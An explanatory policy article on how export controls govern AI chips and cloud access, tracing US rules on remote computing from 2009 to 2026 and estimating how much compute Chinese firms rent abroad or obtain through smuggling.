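# Controls on physical objects and controls on remote access in AI safety

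## Why AI safeguards attach to objects, and what changes when capability is a service

Many safeguards on artificial intelligence are controls on physical things, and export law is the best-known example. Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, enforces this requirement. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement applies even when the company's offices are in another country. Shipping Nvidia's Blackwell chips to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, therefore required a licence whether they went to China or elsewhere, but US law let the company use the chips remotely without one. *The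 Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), citing a *Wall Street Journal* report of November 2025, describes how INF Tech trained AI systems for finance and science over a network, using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has narrowed this gap. Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

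The licence to ship a chip is a custody control, a safeguard that governs who physically holds an object or where it is. INF Tech had remote access, meaning it used the chips over a network from another location. A safeguard on that kind of use is an access control, which governs who may use a capability over a network and for what purpose. Custody controls are also common outside export law. For example, AI companies keep the files of their best models on guarded servers, and researchers test models on machines with no internet connection.

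### Chips, weights and three kinds of cloud service

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply the power, cooling and cabling. Training a model on them produces weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model. Weights are stored as a computer file and can be copied like any other. Running the finished model on new questions is called inference. Inference for a single user takes far fewer chips than training, but inference for millions of users takes more in total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload.

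A developer may publish a model's weights, so that anyone with suitable chips can run it, or keep the weights and sell the model's answers. In the second case, customers never hold the weights. Their software sends requests to the hosted model and receives answers through an interface called an API.

Some machines have no such interface to the outside. They are air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to anything outside. Under the US government definition in USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020), no physical connection joins the two systems, and data crosses between them only manually, under human control, as when someone carries a file across on a memory stick.

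Cloud computing is close to the opposite arrangement. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards institute, describes it as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources, which a customer can take up and give back with little effort. The essential characteristics it lists include "broad network access", which is why a customer can be in Shanghai while the machine is in Indonesia, and "measured service", which is why a provider has usage records to look at.

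The definition divides cloud services into infrastructure, platform and software. An infrastructure customer rents raw machines and runs whatever it likes on them, as a company might to train a model. A platform customer brings its own program or model but leaves the servers and operating systems to the provider, and the same company could train its model this way too. A software customer uses a finished program, as a person does when putting questions to somebody else's model. The research institute IAPS works through these cases in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill in Congress, because the bill's reach depends on which of the three services its definitions name. Authority over infrastructure alone would not cover a company that trains on a managed platform. Authority over software services could extend to AI models themselves, a question that became practical in June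 2026 when a Commerce Department letter about exporting two Claude models led their developer, Anthropic, to switch off access to both.

### Why objects are convenient to control

The standard argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues. The three technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are information, so once someone has published them, others can easily copy them, and deleting the original does not help. Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Compute depends on hardware, which has four properties that make it much easier to govern.

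Large collections of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues consider a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A standard unit of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 units draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A building that uses this much electricity needs permits and a grid connection, and it shows up on satellite images, though a determined owner could put it underground or inside another industrial site.

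Chips are also easy to measure, whereas the talent of a research team has no standard unit. An inspector can count chips, and each has a published speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so a regulator can set a numerical threshold and check whether it is met.

The third property is excludability. A chip has finite throughput, so computing time that one user takes is unavailable to others. Whoever physically holds the chip can keep everyone else from using it, most simply by unplugging the network cable.

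Finally, few firms make the chips, so a government that can influence those firms does not have to find every buyer. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines on which the most advanced chips depend, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of those chips. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

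Sastry and colleagues score compute "high" on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and the concentration of its makers. They score a trained model "low" on detectability and quantifiability, "medium" on excludability, and "high" only on the concentration of its makers. They conclude that rules on the use of AI would not be enough by themselves, because a copy of a model can run on few chips and nobody can find every copy. They argue that governments should also act earlier, on the chips that training needs.

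Later papers keep the four properties but express less confidence in how much they make possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips as only a first step. A government could rule out secret, dangerous AI development if it accounted for nearly all AI chips and also verified that they were doing something else. The second condition concerns how the chips are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says more bluntly that existing policies assume hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

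The most specific challenge is to the use of training compute as a measure of how dangerous a model is. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that users can get better results from a smaller model by spending more compute on each question. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts every tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference has an effective exponent of 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8, which puts it above both thresholds. Many techniques stop helping long before a factor of 10,000, as Ord acknowledges, but developers were raising that limit quickly. The thresholds were meant to regulate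 "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", in Ord's words, and here the danger depends on the use. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that enforcement methods looking for the signature of a very large computation work at present levels of capability, but may not keep working.

None of this refutes the case for controlling chips. Inference at that scale needs many chips, so controlling them stays useful even where a training threshold does not. INF Tech illustrates a problem with the third property, excludability. An export licence determines who holds a chip, but after delivery the holder decides who can use it. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI development takes place on remotely rented chips, and for that reason they want cloud providers to check who their customers are.

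### Three things to control

The four properties come apart when the thing under control is a weights file, or the answers that a hosted model sends out.

| | A chip | A weights file | A stream of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator count it? | Yes, and its computing power is a published number | It can measure the file, but not the number of copies | The provider meters every request |
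| Is it in one place? | Yes, though its user may be anywhere | Only until someone copies it | No, though the weights behind it stay put |
| Does only one party have it at a time? | Yes | No | No |
| Do few firms make it? | Yes | Few firms train the strongest models, but anyone can copy a file | Few firms, unless the weights are public |

Chips are the best suited to physical control, but the scarce resource they provide, computing time, can be used remotely over a network. A weights file is harder to control because it remains a single object only while its owner keeps every copy, and one successful theft ends that permanently. Controls on chips can still limit the damage, since a thief needs chips to run the stolen model. Ord argues that if models come to need far more inference, running one at scale will cost more than training it did. That would make both stolen and published weights less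 useful to anyone without a data centre. *Beyond Training*, however, reports that inference is getting cheaper faster than training is, and that open-weight models are reaching levels of capability that once required cloud-scale equipment.

A model's answers are hardly like objects, because a developer can sell them to any number of customers without handing over the weights. The only limit is the chip time each answer takes. Securing the weights therefore doesn't control who receives the answers or what they do with them.

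### What a service allows that a shipment does not

Services have a considerable advantage of their own. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), chips that the United States sells are "gone forever", into data centres whose users it may not know, while a cloud provider keeps the chips and can shut off access at any stage. If a customer turns out to be a front for an army, the provider can close its account the same day, whereas a shipped chip would have to be physically recovered.

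Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud provider could secure the models on its machines against theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by limiting or ending access. They consider this more flexible and more specific than a control on hardware, because a provider can refuse one customer or one kind of job without affecting others. The billing records and basic technical data that providers already have are probably enough to show whether a large customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the job has used. The provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data to find out what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

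Closer supervision of a service means more intrusion on its users. A licensing officer who stops a crate of chips does not need to know what anyone planned to compute with them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers making cloud providers track very large amounts of inference, and concedes that this is more intrusive than watching for big training runs because the provider must learn something about what the compute is for. Tan reports that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their users' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

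The advantage also belongs to whoever runs the service. CNAS has in mind American companies that rent out chips they keep. INF Tech used chips in Indonesia, and it was primarily the operator there that could cut off its access. A government that allows chips to be exported can recover some of that ability by writing conditions into the export licence. A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register does this by requiring the recipient of the chips to screen its customers and prevent remote access by prohibited parties, and the applicant to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule uses a custody control, the export licence, to impose an access control, which the foreign operator must carry out.

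### Breach and bypass

Custody controls can fail in two ways that need different remedies. One is a breach, in which the object reaches someone the safeguard was meant to keep it from, as in chip smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* cites reports that tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. More inspectors, better tracking and heavier penalties can help here, because the rule covered the right thing and somebody broke it.

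A bypass gives someone the capability without breaking the safeguard. Every chip that INF Tech used stayed in Indonesia, where its exporter had sent it, so even a perfect chip-tracking system would have reported nothing wrong. Similarly, a competitor can bypass the safeguards on a model's weights by buying the model's answers and training its own model on them, which is called distillation. Spending more on the original safeguard does little against a bypass and may encourage it, since customers who cannot get the object have more reason to look for the service. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access to high-end compute "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

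Whether a bypass counts as a failure depends on what the safeguard was for, and people disagree about that. If the chip controls were meant to keep advanced computing power from Chinese AI developers, the rentals defeated them. Tan sets out another reading, in which the US government had reasons to leave the gap open. Doing so kept customers for American technology, may have let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers were doing, and left the government a restriction it could impose later. Tan treats the value of that intelligence as an open question. BIS took the first view in November 2026, when it announced the new rule and described remote computing through third countries as a way to circumvent its existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

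## How US export law came to treat cloud computing as a service, 2009 to 2016

INF Tech could rent chips that nobody could ship to it without a licence. The legal basis for this goes back to a letter BIS wrote in January 2009, when the typical cloud customer was storing data or running ordinary business programs. BIS decided that renting out computing power was a service, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it enforces, cover very few services.

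US export controls mainly cover movement. Villasenor (2016), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, contrasts this with neighbouring areas of law, where jurisdiction often depends on location, while privacy and security depend on access. If controlled data is found on a server in Europe, whether anyone has broken US export law often depends on whether the data was moved there from the United States.

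### Items and acts

The EAR apply to "items", meaning commodities (physical goods), software or technology. Technology here means only the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or a manual. A chip is a commodity, and its design files are technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies the regulations to all items in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain US components or derive from US technology. Published information is mostly exempt.

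Most of these items need no licence for most destinations. The Commerce Control List describes the sensitive ones by their technical characteristics, and items not on the list are classed as EAR99. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

Even then, the requirement applies only when somebody performs one of the acts the regulations define. The wording below comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) and *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016).

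| Act | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | "An actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", "in any manner" | A company ships a chip from Texas to Jakarta, or emails a design file there |
| Reexport | "An actual shipment or transmission" of an item between two foreign countries | The buyer sends the chip on to Malaysia |
| Transfer (in-country) | "a change in end use or end user of an item" inside one foreign country | The buyer sells the chip to another firm in Jakarta |
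| Release | "Visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals technology or source code, or "oral or written exchanges" of either with a foreign person | An engineer explains a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign colleague |
| Deemed export | Sharing technology or source code, "but not object code", with a foreign person who is inside the United States | The same conversation, held in California |

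A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The law treats a deemed export as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Source code is the program text that people write and read, and object code is the version a machine runs.

None of these acts describes a customer abroad who sends a calculation to a computer in Virginia and gets an answer back. The machine stays where it is, and the customer does not need to learn how it works. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) observed that the regulations did not directly discuss cloud computing. Companies therefore asked BIS for advisory opinions, letters that apply the rules to facts the requester describes.

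### Three letters about the cloud

The first request reached BIS in October 2008. The requester described companies that let customers store data or run programs on shared machines over the internet, and added that the provider could not see which application a customer was running. The requester asked whether the EAR covered such a service if the provider transferred no software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

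The letter left several controls in place. A provider that sent the customer controlled software for connecting to the service would be exporting it. Manuals, instructions or consulting that were not publicly available could count as technology. The National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) warned that a provider could unknowingly bring itself under the EAR this way by helping its customers.

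One control, section 744.6 of the EAR, did apply to the service itself. It requires a US person to get a licence before providing any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot ignore strong warning signs, but a provider that cannot see its customers' programs will rarely have any.

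BIS also considered who exports the results of a computation. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States who controls the sending of an item and is a principal party in the transaction, meaning someone who receives its primary benefit. BIS concluded that a foreign customer was not the exporter because it was outside the United States, and that the provider was not the exporter because it did not receive the primary benefit, unless it was acting as the customer's agent. BIS did not identify anyone else as the exporter.

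The part of the 2009 letter most relevant to AI chips concerns a rule on remote access that the EAR already contained. License Exception APP let companies export certain computers without individual licences, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS confirmed that this condition still applied when the owner used such a computer to provide a cloud service. It made an exception for systems that spread work across many machines, where nobody could tell which customer was using which computer, because enforcing the condition there would also have restricted machines that had never been subject to it.

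The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions* page lists the next letter, dated 11 January 2011, as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". Cloud companies in the United States employ foreign nationals as network administrators, who may see controlled technology that customers have stored. BIS reasoned that because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, it made no deemed export when a foreign administrator monitored or screened that data. According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), this covered only data that customers had stored, and the ordinary deemed export rule still applied to staff access to any other controlled technology.

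In Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), Clif Burns thought the reasoning was wrong. Someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States is not an exporter in the ordinary sense, and the deemed-export rule exists to cover that situation. Burns also noted that BIS had not addressed the customer, who might be liable for putting controlled files where foreign staff could read them. The first objection seems right, because the rule would cover very few cases if only an actual exporter could make a deemed export.

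The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to finished software. A "cloud-based storefront" lets customers use all of a program's functions on the store's server instead of downloading it. BIS also told the requester that foreign governments outside a list of favoured countries could use certain restricted encryption programs this way without a licence. The foreign user "sends its data to the cloud for processing" and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. BIS added that there might still be an export of technology.

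The opinion also applied to servers outside the United States. A company could in many cases send the same encryption software to a private firm abroad, which could then open its own storefront. BIS did not consider it a reexport if a foreign government used the software there. A government that needed a licence to obtain a copy could therefore use the program without a licence, whether the server was in the United States or abroad.

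These letters had less legal weight than a regulation. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) told clients that the guidance applied only to the facts discussed. The facts in 2009 included a provider with no view of its customers' applications, which poorly describes a company that rents thousands of AI chips to one customer under a negotiated contract.

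### The 2016 definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed its position in a formal rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which took effect on 1 September 2016 after public comment. In reply to two commenters who had asked about the status of services, BIS said that the EAR do not control "services as such", with two exceptions. One is the weapons provision discussed in the 2009 letter. The other, General Prohibition 10, forbids servicing an item in connection with a violation of the regulations. Outside these exceptions, a company only has to determine whether a commodity, software or technology moves, and need not analyse the service separately.

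Under the rule's new definition of release, an inspection counts only if it actually reveals technology or source code, so "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. An administrator with the password to a folder of controlled designs has received no technology until they open it. This protects cloud companies from much of the risk that the 2011 letter addressed, without relying on the letter's reasoning about who is an exporter. The State Department, which runs the separate controls on arms, had previously treated theoretical access to technical data as an export but dropped that view at the same time, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*.

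Under the 2016 rule, someone who uses a password to extract controlled technology is responsible for doing so, and whoever stored the files is not. BIS gave the example of a hacked database, whose owner is the victim of the theft. But anyone who hands over a password or decryption key knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission they would need to hand over the technology itself. These provisions are access controls in a sense, but they protect information that a user could take away, and they do not apply to a user who only wants to run computations on the machine.

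Object code stayed outside the deemed-export rule, as it had been before 2016. BIS explained that it treats source code as technology for this purpose. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to stop know-how from spreading, because an engineer can learn from source code how a program works and build another, while running the object code mostly shows what the program does. The exclusion covers only transfers inside the United States, so sending object code abroad is still an export of software.

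Encrypted files received their own exclusion. Before 2016, a company that stored controlled designs with a cloud provider had to worry about which countries its files passed through. Under the new rule, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if four conditions hold:

- the data stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, who may be the same person;
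- no third party gets the means to decrypt it;
- the encryption meets a named US government standard or works at least as well;
- nobody intentionally stores the data in Russia or in a country on a list of arms-embargoed destinations.

BIS had first proposed that the data must stay encrypted all the way from sender to recipient. Commenters pointed out that companies routinely decrypt and re-encrypt data inside their own networks, for instance to scan for viruses. BIS agreed to allow this if the decryption happens within the sender's or the recipient's own security boundary and that boundary lies within one country. Since most programs cannot work on encrypted data, the exclusion is more useful for storage than for computing. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, shows that the State Department's rules now contain a matching exclusion for technical data about arms.

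### One computer, four transactions

Suppose a company in Virginia owns a computer on the control list and has a customer in a country to which exporting that computer would require a licence.

If the company ships the computer, it exports a commodity and needs the licence. The law still applies after delivery, because sending the machine to another country would be a reexport and selling it to someone else in the same country would be an in-country transfer.

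The company could instead keep the computer and send the customer its operating software. Sending the software abroad, as source code or object code, is an export, and it needs a licence if the software is on the list for that country. The company could send a properly encrypted copy abroad without this counting as an export, but it would then need permission before supplying the key.

If the customer instead rents time on the machine and runs its own programs, there is no export under BIS's reasoning, unless the company also supplies controlled software or instructions. The company would need a licence if it knew that the work would directly assist one of the prohibited weapons programmes. Otherwise, the machine's power, its place on the control list and the length of the rental make no difference, even though the customer can do most of what an owner could.

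Finally, the company might run the calculation itself and sell only the results. Their legal treatment then depends on what they contain. A weather forecast is not technology in the EAR's sense, so the company can send it freely. If a simulation yields the design of a controlled turbine blade, that design may well be technology. Sending it abroad would then be an export and could need a licence, even though letting a customer use the same computer for a year would not. The company could not rely on the 2009 letter here, since BIS was discussing data that belonged to the customer.

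### Laws that cover services

Other bodies of law regulate services even when no object moves. The clearest example is US sanctions, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. BIS ended its 2009 letter by reminding the requester that OFAC might require a licence to provide services to certain destinations or persons. Morgan Lewis expected OFAC to be concerned with whether US providers supplied cloud services to blocked persons or to anyone in certain countries, such as Syria. In Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, Burns wrote of the 2014 opinion that a storefront that exported no software, in BIS's view, would still violate sanctions if it served customers in Iran.

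Sanctions work here because they depend on who receives a benefit, but they are imprecise. Comprehensive sanctions apply to a few countries, and elsewhere the government has to list people and companies by name. Sanctions do not set a threshold of computing power or distinguish a customer who trains a large model from one who hosts a website.

By contrast, the US arms controls that the State Department administers, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), cover "defense services" as well as weapons and technical data. Such services include helping foreigners design, produce or operate a military item. An American who trains a foreign crew to operate a missile system needs approval even if the crew already owns the missiles. BIS noted in its 2016 rule that the ITAR cover a service only if it is "directly related" to an article on the US Munitions List. Renting out a general-purpose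 computer would not ordinarily qualify.

The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) defines export to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. The regulation also covers technical assistance, which includes advice, training and other technical services. A provider needs authorisation for assistance with a listed item if the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses. Britain also controls electronic transfers of listed software and technology, and some technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction. The European rules count more as assistance than the EAR does, but the help must still relate to a listed item and a sensitive use. They do not clearly cover renting a server to a customer who asks for no help.

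### For and against the BIS reading

The best argument for the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) position that renting out computing is not an export is the text of its rules, which defined an export as a shipment, a transmission or a release. The rules in force before 2016 were slightly more open to the opposite reading, because they counted "any release of technology or software" in a foreign country as an export, and a program whose every function is available on a screen in Jakarta has arguably been released there. But "release" at that time meant inspecting equipment, exchanging information orally or applying know-how abroad, so BIS would have had to read the word more broadly than it was defined. The penalties companies face for breaking these rules are a good reason not to do that.

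Treating every remote session as an export would also have burdened cloud companies, which would have had to find out where each user was and what they were running, even though the vast majority of these services were harmless. BIS argued in 2016 that clear definitions help national security too, because exporters can follow them more easily and prosecutors can enforce them.

Burns, who makes the main opposing argument, argues that someone using Adobe Photoshop on a remote server uses it just as they would from their own hard drive, apart from a slight lag. Burns calls BIS's view of software exports "literalist" because the legal result depends on whether a copy is transferred rather than on what the user can do.

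Disputes over encryption in the 1990s had already exposed this weakness. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that a book containing encryption source code could be exported freely, but that a floppy disk with the same code could not. A few years later, supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code as printed books and scanned the pages in Europe to rebuild the program. The EAR still exclude printed books of encryption source code but generally cover electronic copies.

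Those disputes also produced a broader definition of export. Under the 2016 text of the EAR, making certain encryption software available for transfer to people abroad counts as an export unless the provider takes precautions, such as checking the network addresses of the systems that request it. This rule still concerns copies of software, but it makes the provider responsible for who can reach them. Together with the old condition on access to exported computers, it suggests that export regulations can, in principle, deal with networks.

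On balance, BIS read its regulations correctly in 2009 and 2014, though its 2011 reasoning was weak. It is more open to criticism for leaving the regulations unchanged as computing moved to rented machines. Part 734 sets out only how far BIS has exercised its legal authority, so the absence of a rule on rentals did not prove that BIS lacked the power to write one. Whether it had that power became a practical question once Chinese companies began renting AI chips abroad. Congress has considered settling the question through the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* discusses the act alongside the 2009 and 2011 letters.

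## Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries

INF Tech gained the use of Blackwell chips through three transactions, none of which needed an export licence. The *Wall Street Journal* traced these transactions, and PC Gamer summarised its findings. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Aivres sold 32 server racks, each with about 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat then rented computing time on them to INF Tech.

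The first sale was not an export because Aivres is a US company and the sale took place inside the United States. Tan explains that this is true even if the buyer has a foreign parent. The sale looks suspicious because the Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent. In 2023 the US government added Inspur to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, over claims that Inspur had worked on military supercomputers.

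Aivres did export the racks to Indosat. The licence requirement depended on the destination and the location of the recipient's headquarters, both of which were in Indonesia. BIS did not require a licence for Indonesia until its rule of November 2026. According to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), that rule named Indonesia as one of five countries with an "unacceptable risk of diversion".

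The rental was lawful under BIS's 2009 interpretation because INF Tech worked on finance and health, not on a prohibited weapons programme. Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

According to Fudzilla, Indosat bought the racks in mid-2024 only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer. People from Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder Qi Yuan is a professor, were present around the negotiations. A Chinese company's demand was therefore the reason for the export, but it didn't affect the export's legal treatment, which depended on who took delivery. The racks stayed in Indonesia, although PC Gamer writes that the chips "made their way to China". For INF Tech's engineers, using the chips remotely may have been no different from using them in China.

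### Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba

Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, rents more chips through a longer chain of companies. Datasection, a Japanese company, operates the chips. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* cites a *Barron's* report that Datasection had announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney. Datasection described the user only as one of the world's largest cloud providers, but a person familiar with the matter identified it as Tencent. Most of the chips may be in Australia, although they are often described as being in Japan. *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*, by Lee and Chen, describes an order of 10,000 chips for Sydney. If that order is part of the 15,000, about 5,000 would be left for Osaka.

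Tencent does not deal with Datasection directly. The *Financial Times*, as Wccftech quotes it, reported contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with a customer that had a relationship with Datasection "via a third party". The third party is probably NauNau Japan, a Tokyo company. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that Datasection earned 30.5 billion yen from NauNau in the financial year to March 2026, essentially all of its revenue from AI infrastructure. A regulator who checked only Datasection's direct customer would therefore find another Japanese company, and Datasection has not named the customer behind NauNau, citing confidentiality.

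Again, no Chinese company took delivery of any hardware. An Nvidia spokesperson told *Barron's* that the export rules allow such clouds "by design", provided approved firms build and run them outside the controlled countries.

TikTok's creator, ByteDance, and the online retailer Alibaba have rented chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced language models. TechSpot cites sources who describe a steady move to foreign sites from April 2025, when the US government tightened its controls on the H20. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits. The tighter controls thus gave Chinese companies a reason to rent stronger chips, including some related to the H100. Non-Chinese companies own and run these sites, and a data-centre executive in Singapore called renting from them "an obvious choice" for customers who want the best hardware and want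 to comply with the rules.

Nvidia's field operations, finance and compliance teams must clear every cloud partner before the partner receives chips, according to a company statement in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*. The statement does not mention the customers who rent the chips from these partners.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* identifies a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance and involves Oracle, a large American cloud company. ChinaTalk considers the size of this cluster the largest unknown in its estimate of the total compute that Chinese companies rent.

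### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies know how much computing they rent to Chinese customers, but they do not publish it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer, so researchers rely on press reports, tender documents and company accounts.

The results are in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5. The unit leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running trained models). ChinaTalk notes that an H20 scores far below an H100 but may be better at inference.

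*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), a post on the Substrate newsletter, calculates a lower and an upper bound on this amount. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip designers sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the computing that American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and breaking down a residual category of buyers reduces this to about 9 million. Chinese companies could not have been renting more than that, because it is everything that was available to rent, but nothing suggests that they were renting close to that much.

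The lower bound of 670,000 comes from rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near this bound if the reports are accurate. IAPS calculates that even this number would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60%.

ChinaTalk's median is higher, at 1,026,000, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes, which was narrow for INF Tech, because reporters had a chip count, and wide for the Johor cluster. Zakaria added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and recorded the totals. This shows how the uncertainties combine, but it cannot correct a bad guess about the multiplier.

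The two central figures are close, but King and Zakaria probably relied on much of the same reporting about Southeast Asia, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The best-documented cases account for very little of either total. INF Tech's and Tencent's chips together come to about 43,000 H100-equivalents, less than 7% of King's lower bound. Tan points out that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. If rental undermines the chip controls, it does so mainly through a few very large sites, which are the ones the public knows least about.

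In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino attempted a check based on demand. Corvino estimated that running China's AI services takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working around the clock. Since chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, this implies 431,000 chips, and another 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which gives 2.8 million. Zakaria's count of China's whole supply, including rentals, came to the same number, but the match is weak evidence because Corvino's result depends heavily on the assumed share. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. Corvino's 20% also applies to chips China has bought, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips that Chinese companies only rent.

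Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs, and Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their leading models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign sites. But training needs very fast connections between the chips inside a cluster, and the engineers who start the job can be far away. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested a more plausible obstacle, China's own restrictions on sending its users' data abroad.

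### Rented chips and smuggled chips

Renting chips abroad bypasses the chip controls, unlike smuggling, which breaches them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combined two calculations of the same quantity to get this estimate.

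One calculation starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from supply chains or went missing. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or overstated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The median estimate from this calculation was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

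The other calculation starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell, from about 200 to 12,000 a year. It then added an allowance for chips that companies smuggle for their own use without a dealer, which gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | Range |
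|---|---|---|---|
| King | Rented | 670,000 | Up to about 9 million |
| ChinaTalk | Rented | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

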